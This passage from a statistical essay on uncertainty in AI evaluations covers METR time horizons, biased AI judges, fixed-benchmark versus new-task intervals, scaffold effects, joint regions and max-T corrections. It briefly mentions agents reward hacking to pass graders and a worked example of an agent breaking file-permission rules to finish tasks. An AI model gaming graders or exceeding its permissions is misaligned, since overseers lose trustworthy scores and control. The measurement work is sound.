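METR has since moved to longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's newest estimates and has appendices on how it estimates difficulty and on diagnostics for the time horizon. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

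Longer tasks should relieve the crowding at the top of the old suite, but their time labels are less reliable. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, compared with 29% in the old one. If the errors in those estimates are independent and as large as Barry found, averaging over 20 tasks reduces them to a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. But adding tasks won't reduce any error shared by everyone who estimates week-long projects.

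There is also little reason to assume that the curve stays straight. Nguyen and Fithian warn that f could bend again beyond the lengths in the data. A bootstrap of a logistic fit can't reveal this, because it fits a curve of the same shape to every resample.

Paying people to spend a week on each of a few dozen tasks would be expensive, but even a small random sample of measured times would show whether the estimates are systematically too high or too low. An analyst could then resample that calibration data together with the AI results, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the estimated times.

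### Judges that make the same mistake every time

Grading is the other large input that METR's bootstrap holds fixed. A program scores each run, and METR then looks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. An unflagged hack counts as a success in the original data and in every resample that includes it.

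Automatic scores can also accurately measure what they are designed to check and still be too generous for the reader's purpose. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. In the real programming tasks described earlier, for example, code passed the projects' tests but was not ready to use.

Many suites have no program that can check an answer, so testers ask another language model to grade it. Let s be the share of correct answers that the judge passes and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the true accuracy is π, the expected score is:

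q = sπ + f(1 − π)

Take a model with a true accuracy of 70%, and a judge that passes 98% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. The expected score is 73.1%, which is 3.1 points too high. Even with independent items and a perfectly valid bootstrap for q, coverage of the true accuracy falls quickly as the suite grows:

| Items | Half-width of 95% interval (points) | Coverage of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
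| 200 | 6.1 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 0.1% |

With 200 items, the sampling error is large enough to hide most of the error that comes from outside the items, and increasing the test to 5,000 items gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Comparing two models removes some of this bias, but only if s and f are the same for both, in which case a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.3. If the judge passes 15% of one model's wrong answers but only 5% of the other's, perhaps because the first model's style is more convincing, two models with the same true accuracy of 70% will appear 3 points apart. On a large enough suite, that difference will be statistically significant under the bootstrap.

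Rerunning the judge on the same answers measures only its random variation. Measuring its bias requires grades from a more accurate source. Suppose the tester has 5,000 judged items and gives another 400 random items to both the judge and careful human graders. The tester removes the bias by subtracting the average gap between the judge's and humans' grades on the 400 items from the judge's average score on the 5,000. The corrected 95% interval would extend about 2.7 points either side of the score, compared with 4.5 points for the 400 human grades alone. To bootstrap the interval, the tester resamples both sets of items and recomputes the corrected score each time.

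The corrected interval is more than twice as wide as the original because it now includes the tester's uncertainty about the judge. But it is still computed as if the human grades were correct. If the human graders and the judge both mistake a fluent but wrong proof for a correct one, the gap between their grades will be zero on that item, and the error will stay in the score.

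## Whether the target is the fixed benchmark or tasks not yet seen

A judge's bias is an error whatever the tester wants to know, but differences in difficulty between items add error only if the tester wants to generalise beyond those items.

Suppose a suite has 200 items, and a model always solves 100 of them and never solves the other 100. It scores 50% every time, so there is no uncertainty about how well it does on this suite. But if the items are a sample from a wider population of tasks, another draw of 200 could have contained 93 or 108 that the model can solve. The standard error for that population is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from 43% to 57%. The item bootstrap gives this interval, which is right for new tasks but far too wide for the benchmark itself.

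### Splitting the variance of a score

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving item i on a single run. The between-item variance σ_b² measures how much pᵢ differs across the population of items. The within-item variance σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and measures how much results vary between runs of the same item. With n items and k independent runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

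- for the new-task target, (σ_b² + σ_w²/k)/n
- for the fixed-benchmark target, σ_w²/(nk)

The fixed-benchmark formula has no σ_b² term because repeating the evaluation would use the same items. The number of runs k divides only σ_w², so extra runs can't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of items.

The table compares the model above with one that has a 50% chance on every item.

| 200 items | Solves half always, half never | 50% chance on every item |
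|---|---|---|
| Between-item variance σ_b² | 0.25 | 0 |
| Within-item variance σ_w² | 0 | 0.25 |
| Standard error for this benchmark, 1 run | 0 | 3.5 points |
| Standard error for new tasks, 1 run | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard error for this benchmark, 25 runs | 0 | 0.7 points |
| Standard error for new tasks, 25 runs | 3.5 points | 0.7 points |

With one run per item, both models produce about 100 passes and 100 failures, so a tester cannot use the data to tell them apart. A tester who wants an interval for the fixed benchmark therefore needs at least two runs per item.

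Real suites also differ in this way. NIST compared two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question. For right-or-wrong grades, σ_b² and σ_w² add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the accuracy, so two tasks with the same accuracy can differ only in how that total is split. Extra runs would help more on the logic questions because σ_w² is a larger share of the total there.

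Whether one model beats another can also depend on the target. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in accuracy on a benchmark but not across the population of similar questions. Suppose models A and B each get the same items right on every run, and of 200 items, only A is right on 20 and only B is right on 10. A is certainly 5 points better on this benchmark. For new tasks, the standard error of A's lead is 2.7 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so B might still be the better model.

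### One interval, wrong in both directions

Testers who run each item several times sometimes pool all the runs and treat them as independent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. For the typical model, the confidence interval from the 495 pooled runs was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for these 99.

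Pooling gives a variance of (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(nk). For new tasks, the between-item part, σ_b², should be divided only by n, so the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²) is the intraclass correlation. For the fixed benchmark, σ_b² should be left out, so the interval is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). The median ρ was 0.744, so with five runs both factors should be about 2.

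Zhou and colleagues then simulated 1,000 datasets with the variance components of one model, Qwen-Plus, and counted how often three nominal 95% intervals contained each target.

| Interval | Average width (points) | Coverage for new problems | Coverage for these problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 495 runs | 8.4 | 66.6% | 100% |
| Resample problems, keep their runs | 16.9 | 94.7% | 100% |
| Count only run-to-run noise | 4.1 | 34.7% | 93.6% |

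The cluster bootstrap in the second row is valid for both targets because its interval covers each about as often as it should, or more. For the fixed benchmark, though, the interval is four times as wide as necessary. Applying the fixed-benchmark interval to new problems is a more dangerous mistake, because it will miss the true value about two times in three.

The distinction also affects whether a leaderboard can separate models. Using intervals for new problems, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models.

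### What extra runs can buy

With k runs per task, the interval for the fixed benchmark keeps shrinking as 1/√k, but the interval for new tasks never gets narrower than √ρ times its single-run width. In the LeetCode data, even unlimited runs would narrow the new-task interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the model that gained most. On average, models had the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little run-to-run noise to average out.

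The best number of runs depends on cost. If a new verified item costs c_item and a run costs c_run, the most precise design for a fixed budget uses

k* = √((σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_item/c_run))

runs per item. With Zhou and colleagues' estimates, a second run starts to be worth considering when an item costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs are best when it costs about 88. These figures hold for one benchmark at a low sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's outputs are). Higher temperatures usually make runs more variable, so repetition would probably buy more. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, mainly because a tester can't estimate ρ or the fixed-benchmark interval without them.

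### Asking how many problems a model can solve

The average observed success rate is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, even with one run per item. Other metrics depend nonlinearly on pᵢ, the model's success probability on each item. Examples are the share of problems a model solves at least half the time and pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds. Researchers use such metrics to study whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

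The common approach is a plug-in bootstrap, which uses each problem's observed success rate in place of its true success rate pᵢ, computes the metric, and resamples the problems. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, simulated 135 combinations of benchmark size, number of runs, target and distribution of success rates. The plug-in bootstrap's coverage was clearly below 95% in 41 of them, and zero in the worst case.

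The cause is a bias that resampling problems can't reveal. One of Ye's targets gives a problem full credit if the model solves it at least 1% of the time, and proportionally less below that. A problem with a true success rate of exactly 1% should get full credit. But in 32 runs the model has a 72% chance (0.99³²) of failing every time, in which case the plug-in method gives no credit. The problem's expected credit is therefore 0.28 instead of 1. Adding more such problems would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Increasing the number of runs to 128 raises the expected credit to 0.65.

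Ye replaces the plug-in estimate with a search over all the distributions of success rates that are compatible with the results:

1. For each of about 30 thresholds j, fixed in advance, compute the share of problems that the model solved in at least j of its runs.
2. Take a candidate distribution of success rates, and calculate what each share should be on average if that candidate were true.
3. Calculate the run-to-run variance V that the candidate implies for each threshold, and keep the candidate if every observed share is within √(2LV/n) + L/(3n) of its expected value. Here n is the number of problems and L = ln(2J/0.05), where J is the number of thresholds.
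4. Find the lowest and highest values of the metric among the candidates that remain. These are the ends of the interval.

V and the expected shares are both averages over the candidate distribution, so the infinitely many candidates can be searched with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Ye calls the result the variance-adaptive region. It extends the idea behind the Wilson interval from a single rate to a distribution of rates.

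When a model always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the other half, the true distribution implies no run-to-run variance. With 200 problems and 31 thresholds, the tolerance in step 3 is then 1.2 points. It would be 14.5 points if the method also counted differences between problems as sampling noise.

The region covers the fixed-benchmark target at least 95% of the time for any number of problems or runs and any set of success rates, as long as the runs are independent. The guarantee applies to all bounded metrics of this type at once, including ones the analyst picks after seeing the results. The guarantee comes from a proof. The main simulations had only 15 to 30 repetitions per setting, too few to establish 95% coverage on their own.

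The guarantee makes the intervals wider. In a separate check with 100,000 draws per setting, the true distribution failed the tests in step 3 at most 0.2% of the time, although the guarantee allows 5%. Ye compared the region with AMARI, a method by Ignatiadis and Wager that handles one metric at a time, relies on a large-sample approximation and targets the wider population. The table gives the median ratio of Ye's width to AMARI's, so figures above 1 mean Ye's interval is wider.

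| | 32 runs | 128 runs | 512 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated benchmarks, fixed-benchmark target | 1.31 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Stored runs of real models, fixed-benchmark target | 1.41 | 1.29 | not tested |
| Simulated benchmarks, new-task target | 1.98 | 2.14 | 2.33 |

Ye's method is therefore most useful for someone who has hundreds of runs per problem and wants to know about those exact problems. For a single metric on new tasks, AMARI is the better choice, and Ye recommends it.

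Ye also compared a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a version given further reinforcement learning. Both models attempted each of 1,060 mathematics problems 128 times. By Ye's method, the share of problems solved at least half the time was 1.5 to 15.6 points higher for the trained version. The plug-in bootstrap gave nearly the same interval, 1.6 to 14.8. But for the original model's pass@1024, the plug-in interval was 87.1% to 90.9%, while Ye's was 88.5% to 100%. The model may still have a small chance of solving a problem it failed 128 times, and 128 attempts can't show how many such problems it would solve in 1,024.

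### When judges, languages and scaffolds vary too

An evaluation often samples more than items and runs. Several AI judges may grade every answer, or several scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its outputs into actions) may run every task. Statisticians call such designs crossed, because every item can be paired with every judge. Resampling by a single grouping isn't enough here, as with the Facebook data described earlier.

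Suppose 10 judges each grade a model's answers to the same 200 items on a scale of 0 to 100. Items differ with a standard deviation of 30 points, judges differ in strictness by 5, and the remaining variation in single grades is 20. The tester wants to generalise to new items and new judges. The expected variance under each resampling scheme gives these standard errors:

| What the tester resamples | Standard error (points) |
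|---|---|
| Single grades | 0.8 |
| Items, with all their grades | 2.2 |
| Judges, with all their grades | 1.6 |
| Items and judges, separately | 2.7 |
| True value | 2.7 |

The scheme that works is the pigeonhole bootstrap, which Owen (2007) studied for data such as film ratings. The tester puts the grades in a table, draws rows at random with replacement, independently draws columns the same way, and keeps the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. In Owen's example of 100 million Netflix ratings, a rating belonged, on average, to a film with about 56,200 ratings, so resampling single ratings would understate the films' contribution to the variance by roughly that factor.

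The close match in the table is partly luck, because no bootstrap is exact for crossed data. McCullagh (2000) proved this in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, even for the plain average of a complete table in which the effects have constant variances. The pigeonhole bootstrap's variance is the sum of the spread of row averages, the spread of column averages, and the spread of single cells. All three include the cells' leftover noise, so the method counts that noise about three times. This hardly matters with many rows and columns, provided that items or judges differ. If neither do, the interval is √3 (about 1.7) times as wide as it should be.

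*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid in large samples for averages and smooth metrics. This is compatible with McCullagh's negative result because, as the table grows, real differences between rows or columns eventually outweigh the triple-counted noise. Owen and Eckles's *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extended the approach to three or more factors, using the multiplied random weights that Bakshy and Eckles later tested at Facebook. Menzel's *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions* shows that no procedure can approximate the average's distribution uniformly well across all patterns of two-way dependence, but it presents a bootstrap that adapts to the pattern in the data and is correct in the limit for any fixed pattern.

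Whether to resample a factor or hold it fixed depends on the claim, for languages as for jailbreak templates. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four models on the same question-answering task in several languages. The models' scores had standard deviations of 5 to 12 points between languages, but the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers together produced a standard deviation of only about 1 point within a language. For the most variable model, an average over 12 languages would have a standard error of 3.5 points if those languages represent many others, and 0.4 if they are the only ones of interest.

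Someone who claims that larger models score higher on a benchmark is generalising over models, and so might resample models too. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that the entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are not independent draws, because many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Resampling whole families of models would be safer than resampling individual entries.

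### When more tasks stop helping

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this reasoning to leaderboards of AI agents in October. Their main dataset has 29,923 runs of 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. They asked how reliably a benchmark ranks models, where reliability is the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores that models would get on average over all the conditions the claim covers. With n tasks and s scaffolds, it is:

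reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n + σ_MS²/s + σ_e²/(ns))

σ_M² is the variance of lasting differences between models. σ_MT² comes from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, σ_MS² from models suiting particular scaffolds, and σ_e² is everything else. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but leaves σ_MS²/s untouched, so reliability can't rise above σ_M²/(σ_M² + σ_MS²/s).

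Across the nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would raise the estimated reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. If that estimate is accurate, reaching 0.75 would require about 17 times as many scaffolds, even with unlimited tasks. More tasks alone could raise reliability above 0.75 on only two benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode.

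The same data are much more reliable for claims about a model together with its scaffold, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for the models alone. A company choosing an agent to deploy can rely on the figures for the combined system, since a good match between model and scaffold is part of what it would be buying. A reader who uses the same ranking to judge which underlying model is stronger needs the figures for the models alone.

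A bootstrap of the tasks gives error bars for the system, because every resample uses the same scaffold. Resampling scaffolds too would work poorly here because each benchmark had only two or three. With two, the bootstrap captures on average half of the variance that scaffolds contribute. Hardy and colleagues instead used a Bayesian model, which pools information across benchmarks but can't make up for missing data. They estimated the agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The conclusion that scaffolds limit the reliability of these rankings is more secure than any single estimate.

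If the goal is to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading tasks over more benchmarks works better than enlarging one. For the same number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The projection assumes that additional benchmarks are about as informative as the existing ones and cost nothing to set up. Rankings on four other benchmarks give it some support. They agreed better with the model effects estimated from the pooled data than with simple average scores, although each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models.

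### Is a hand-picked suite a sample of anything?

All the new-task intervals above assume that the items are random draws from a population. But benchmark developers usually choose items by hand, and critics doubt that such a population exists.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examines language models that decide which papers belong in a systematic review of research. It argues that when humans have labelled every abstract found for a review, the dataset is the complete population and "the concept of sampling error is meaningless". Anyone who reports a confidence interval should therefore specify which population it refers to. The argument is right for that one review, except that results can vary between runs, which repeated prompts can measure. But a research team choosing a tool cares how it will perform on the team's next review. For that purpose, each past review counts as only one sampling unit,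 and thousands of labelled abstracts from one topic provide little information about how much performance varies between topics.

NIST observes that evaluators often want to say more about a model than its score on a list of questions, which makes accuracy across similar questions a reasonable target. Hardy and colleagues describe the population of questions more concretely, treating a benchmark's tasks as draws from the process its developers used to build and grade them. The interval then describes how much the score might change if the same developers produced another set of tasks in the same way.

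This is the best defence of the new-task interval, and it is good enough for many suites, but it also limits what the interval supports. Hardy and colleagues note that generalising to similar tasks doesn't show that a benchmark represents real-world use. The gap can be large. METR's time horizons, for example, are much shorter for visual computer use than for software. Even a simple selection rule can fail to give a random sample. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems on LeetCode, which they describe as a census of one period, and they say that treating these problems as a sample from a wider population is an idealisation. Their interval doesn't account for the possibility that the next year's problems will be harder.

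If the suite is a poor match for the population, its score is shifted by an amount that adding items won't reduce. Suppose a model solves 90% of routine requests and 30% of hard ones, and 60% of real requests are routine. Its accuracy on real requests is 66%. A suite with 500 requests of each kind will give about 60%, with an item-bootstrap standard error of 1.5 points, so the 95% interval will usually miss 66%. If the developer knows the real mix, reweighting the two groups corrects the estimate to about 66%. Resampling within each group and applying the same weights gives a standard error of 1.1 points. Reweighting corrects only for differences the developer recorded, and only if the items within each group are representative.

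Selecting items by how a model performed on them causes a worse problem. Suppose two models always solve the same 60% of a pool of items and have a 50% chance on each of the rest, so both have an accuracy of 80%. To make a hard suite, the developer runs the older model once and keeps only the items it failed. Both models have a 50% chance on each of these items, so the newer model scores about 50%, but the older model's recorded score is 0%. The newer model will be far ahead in every bootstrap resample. Running the older model again on these items would remove the false lead, but both scores would still be about 30 points below the models' accuracy on the original pool.

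## Whether several metrics and models are covered jointly

A developer who releases a model usually publishes a table of several capability and safety scores, with a column for each competitor. Readers draw conclusions that depend on many of those numbers at once. Separate 95% intervals don't support such conclusions, because the intervals all contain their true values at once less than 95% of the time. A joint region does, but the tester has to choose its shape and resample in a way that preserves how the errors depend on each other.

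### One suite, two metrics and three regions

Suppose an agent attempts 400 independent tasks, and on each it can save effort by breaking a rule, such as opening a file it has no permission to read. The tester records whether it completed the task (capability) and whether it kept to the rules (safety):

| | Kept to the rules | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 96 | 144 |
| Did not complete it | 144 | 16 |

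Both scores are 60%, each with a standard error of 2.45 points. The agent completed 90% of the tasks on which it broke a rule but only 40% of the others, so the two results have a correlation of −0.5 across tasks. The errors in the two averages have the same correlation, so a sample of tasks that overstates the agent's capability also tends to understate its safety.

The simplest region is a box made from the two separate 95% intervals. It extends 4.8 points either side of each score and contains both true values 91% of the time. Widening both intervals to 2.21 standard errors, or 5.4 points, either side raises this joint coverage to 95%.

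An ellipse takes account of the correlation. The tester computes the covariance matrix Σ of the bootstrap points and keeps every candidate pair of true values μ for which

(m − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − μ) ≤ 5.99

where m is the observed pair and 5.99 is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

A region can also take its shape directly from the bootstrap cloud. The tester ranks the B points by how central they are, keeps the most central 95% and draws a boundary around them. A likelihood version smooths the cloud into a density and keeps the densest part. A data-depth version might score each point by the smallest share of the cloud on one side of any line through it.

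| Region | Reach on each metric (points) | Joint coverage | Contains 65% completed, 65% within the rules? | Contains 65% completed, 55% within the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate 95% intervals | ±4.8 | 91% | no | no |
| Widened box | ±5.4 | 95% | yes | yes |
| Ellipse | ±6.0 | 95% | no | yes |
| Most central 95% of the cloud | about ±6.0 | about 95% | no | yes |

With 400 tasks and plain averages, the cloud is close to normal, so the last two regions nearly coincide. The ellipse has 17% less area than the widened box and rules out the possibility that the agent is better than it looked on both metrics. But the box has tighter limits on each metric, and it is the only one of these shapes that fits in a table as a ± next to each number. With five or ten metrics, that is usually reason enough to choose the box.

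A developer doesn't need a joint region for the common rule of releasing a model only if it passes a threshold on every metric. Suppose the developer checks each metric with a one-sided 95% bound. If the model's true value on some metric fails the threshold, that metric's bound will clear it at most 5% of the time, so the chance of wrongly releasing the model is also at most 5%. Joint coverage matters when readers can pick out whichever results look interesting.

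### When the region bends

An ellipse is a good summary only if each metric is roughly linear in the item results over the range of the sampling error. Metrics near a boundary, ratios with small denominators and values extrapolated from a fitted curve often aren't. For a safety metric with one failure in 300 prompts, the ellipse would extend down to a failure rate of −0.5%.

The time horizon example from METR's method curves more sharply. With success on one-hour tasks fixed at 80%, the horizon was 11 hours when success on 16-hour tasks was 45%, and 150 hours when it was 65%. If the tester plots the horizon against long-task success, the resamples lie along a curve that gets steadily steeper. An ellipse fitted to them would include negative horizons and combinations far from any resample, such as 65% success with an 11-hour horizon.

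A better scale can straighten the region. Taking the logarithm of the horizon helps here, but the curve still gets steeper. If the tester instead plots the log-odds of long-task success against 1/log(horizon in hours), the points fall exactly on a line. The tester can then compute the ellipse on that scale and convert its boundary back to hours.

Huang and He (2024), in *Nonlinear Regression Analysis*, distinguish curvature that a change of scale can reduce from curvature that belongs to the model itself, and report that the second kind is usually much smaller. They simulated data from y = b₁x/(b₂ + x), a curve that levels off as x grows, and compared the ellipse for b₁ and b₂ with a likelihood-ratio region, which keeps every pair of parameters that fits the data nearly as well as the best pair. The two regions had very different shapes with 50 observations but were closer with 100, because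 a smaller sampling error covers a shorter stretch of the curve.

A region that follows the shape of the cloud doesn't assume an ellipse, but it has the same problems as the percentile interval with small suites and zero failures. Its shape also depends on how centrality is measured. Shin and Oh (2024), in *Geometric quantile-based measures of multivariate distributional characteristics*, note that one popular type of contour may follow the data poorly when the cloud isn't round, and that its extreme contours can extend beyond the data. Rescaling the metrics first to make the cloud roughly round reduces the problem.

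### The max-T box

The factor of 2.21 in the widened box came from the correlation between the two metrics. The max-T method finds this factor by resampling, for any number of metrics:

1. Compute the K metrics m₁, …, m_K on the original data.
2. Draw B resamples of the right unit (items or clusters), and recompute all K metrics on each resample.
3. For each metric k, calculate s_k, the standard deviation of its B resampled values.
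4. For each resample, find the largest standardised error, T* = max over k of |m*_k − m_k| / s_k.
5. Take q, the 95th percentile of the B values of T*.
6. Report m_k ± q·s_k for every metric.

If the largest of the K errors is below q, all of them are, so all K intervals contain their true values. A studentized version divides each error by the standard error computed from that resample instead of s_k.

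Bonferroni's correction needs no resampling. It divides the permitted 5% error equally among the K intervals. Šidák's correction gives each interval a confidence level of 0.95^(1/K), which is exactly right for independent errors and safe for normal errors with any correlation. A tester can also project the joint ellipse, which becomes an ellipsoid with more than two metrics, onto each axis in turn. For five metrics with normal errors, these methods compare as follows:

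| Method | Half-width (standard errors) | Joint coverage if errors are independent | Items needed to keep the uncorrected width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.96 | 77% | 1× |
| Šidák, or max-T with independent errors | 2.57 | 95% | 1.72× |
| Bonferroni | 2.58 | 95.1% | 1.73× |
| Projection of the ellipsoid | 3.33 | 99.6% | 2.88× |

The projection is so wide because the ellipsoid covers every weighted combination of the five metrics as well as the metrics themselves. It is wider than necessary for someone who only needs intervals for the five metrics.

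Max-T gains little from moderate correlation. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, q falls only from 2.57 to 2.51, and at 0.9 it is still about 2.3. Bonferroni and Šidák are therefore reasonable defaults for a few metrics, and max-T becomes worthwhile when many metrics are near-duplicates.

For right-or-wrong classifiers, a formula can give the same kind of box. *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (Yuan and Jiang, 2025) uses the delta method to estimate the correlations between metrics such as accuracy, precision and F1, then finds q from a normal distribution with those correlations. Its example scores three classifiers on 10,000 cases, using accuracy and F0.5 (a version of F1 that gives precision more weight). The six intervals imply a q of about 2.6, compared with 2.64 for Bonferroni. The joint intervals are still narrow enough to show both that one classifier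 has the lowest accuracy and that a different one has the lowest F0.5.

Yuan and Jiang also add a small amount to each variance, which generalises a standard correction for single proportions. This keeps an interval from shrinking to almost zero width when the estimated variance is close to zero, a case where an uncorrected max-T bootstrap performs poorly.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

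Models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at coding, so the two scores might have a correlation of 0.9 across a leaderboard. This correlation comes from real differences in ability, while the sampling errors come from the draw of items. If the mathematics and coding items are drawn separately, drawing an easy set of mathematics problems doesn't make an easy set of coding problems more likely, so the correlation across models is not a reason to shrink the joint region.

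The reverse can also happen. In the example above, the errors in one agent's completion and rule-keeping scores have a correlation of −0.5. The two scores could still rise together across many agents if newer agents are both more capable and better behaved.

The errors in two scores are correlated to the extent that the scores share units. Suppose one suite has n₁ independent items and another has n₂, with n₀ items in both, and let r be the correlation between the two results on a shared item. Only the shared items contribute to the covariance. If all results on each metric have the same variance, the correlation between the errors in the two averages is

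r × n₀ / √(n₁n₂)

Two 500-item suites that share 100 items, with r = 0.8, have errors with a correlation of only 0.16. The correlation would be 0.8 if the suites were identical and zero if they shared no items.

The way to resample follows from what the scores share:

| What the metrics share | How to resample |
|---|---|
| The same items, such as accuracy and cost on each task | Draw items once and carry over the whole row |
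| Different items from the same passages or templates | Draw passages or templates once and apply the draw to both suites |
| The same runs, such as success and rule-breaking in one attempt | Keep each run's results together |
| Nothing that the tester sampled | Draw from each suite separately, keeping its size fixed |

When a user adds a second metric such as cost or latency, Arawjo's evalstats package follows the first rule and resamples both metrics together to show which models might offer the best trade-off.

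Mistakes in the last row are easy to miss. If a tester puts two unrelated suites side by side in a spreadsheet and resamples row numbers, the bootstrap treats item 17 of one suite as paired with item 17 of the other. This does little harm if the rows are in random order. But if both files run from easy to hard, it creates a strong, spurious positive correlation, and q comes out too small.

### The difference between two models

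Comparisons between models usually do have correlated errors, because the models answer the same items. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores of models A and B on item i. The difference in their averages is the average of the n item differences aᵢ − bᵢ. With independent items, the covariances between different items vanish, so

Var(Ā − B̄) = (1/n²) Σ Var(aᵢ − bᵢ) = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) / n

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. If the models have equal variances and r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of items. A bootstrap gets this right if it draws the items once and scores both models on that draw. If it draws separately for each model, it loses the last term and the interval is too wide.

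For the same reason, readers shouldn't judge the difference between two models by whether their error bars overlap. If r = 0.5 and each model's score has a standard error of s, the difference also has a standard error of s. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.96s, but the two models' separate intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92s. A tester who cares about differences should include them directly in the joint confidence set.

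*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends this to several models. With four equally good simulated models on 400 shared questions, uncorrected paired tests found at least one false difference among the six pairs 19.2% of the time. The rate would be 26.5% for six independent tests, so sharing the questions lowered it somewhat. Bonferroni's correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

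The real-data example in the August 2026 paper compares six open models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their accuracies run from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, whether or not the tests used pairing, and three of the five survived a Bonferroni or Holm correction. (Holm's method tests the smallest p-value at Bonferroni's strict level and relaxes the level step by step after each success.)

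Mandujano Reyes observes that pairing barely changed which differences were significant before the Bonferroni correction. Pairing matters more after the correction. The paired standard error was about 1.28 points, while the models' separate standard errors imply about 1.6 without pairing. With 15 comparisons, the corrected threshold is 2.94 standard errors, so a gap must exceed about 3.8 points with pairing and 4.7 without. Three gaps are large enough with pairing, but only the 5.3-point gap between the best and worst models is large enough without it.

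One of the three, the 3.8-point gap between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, is borderline. It was significant in the paired tests but just missed the 0.0033 cutoff in a mixed model that Mandujano Reyes also considers correct (p = 0.0034), so it is weak evidence that the two models differ.

The mixed model gives each of the 14 subjects an effect that raises or lowers all six models equally, so the effect cancels out of every difference between models. The resulting intervals apply to new questions on the same subjects. If some models are especially good at law and others at chemistry, generalising to new subjects requires a term that lets subject effects differ between models, or a bootstrap that resamples whole subjects.

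### Fifty comparisons from one set of draws

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual evaluation published in October, uses the max-T method. It studies classifiers that act on a request only when their confidence is at least 90% and pass the rest to a person. "Coverage" in the title means the share of requests that the classifier handles automatically. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was given the same 150 requests in 51 languages, and it handled 60% of the English requests automatically but only 29% of the Swahili ones.

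Each bootstrap draw picked one set of 150 requests and applied it to all 51 languages, which preserves the dependence between the languages' scores and between their differences from English. A request that is vague in English is often vague in Swahili too, so using the same requests for both makes the estimated difference more precise. The paper's interval for the English–Swahili gap implies a standard error of about 4.2 points, compared with 5.5 if the two languages had used separate requests. All 50 differences also use the same English score, so a draw that happens to favor English inflates all of them.

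Yao and colleagues computed 20,000 draws and found q = 3.18. Bonferroni's factor for 50 comparisons is 3.29, so even here the correlation narrowed the intervals by only about 3%. Correcting at all mattered much more. With separate intervals, 37 languages fell significantly below English, but only 23 did with joint intervals. A larger study with 1,000 requests found 45 for the same model using joint intervals, so more data made up for the findings lost to the correction.

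For a measure of calibration error (the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy), q was 3.48, higher than Bonferroni's factor. That can't happen if the resampled errors follow a normal curve centred on the observed value. Calibration error adds up absolute gaps, and the paper describes its estimates on 150 items as noisy and biased, so the resampled values are probably off-centre or heavy-tailed. Max-T widened the intervals to account for this, which Bonferroni with a normal factor would not have done, but max-T can't remove the bias.

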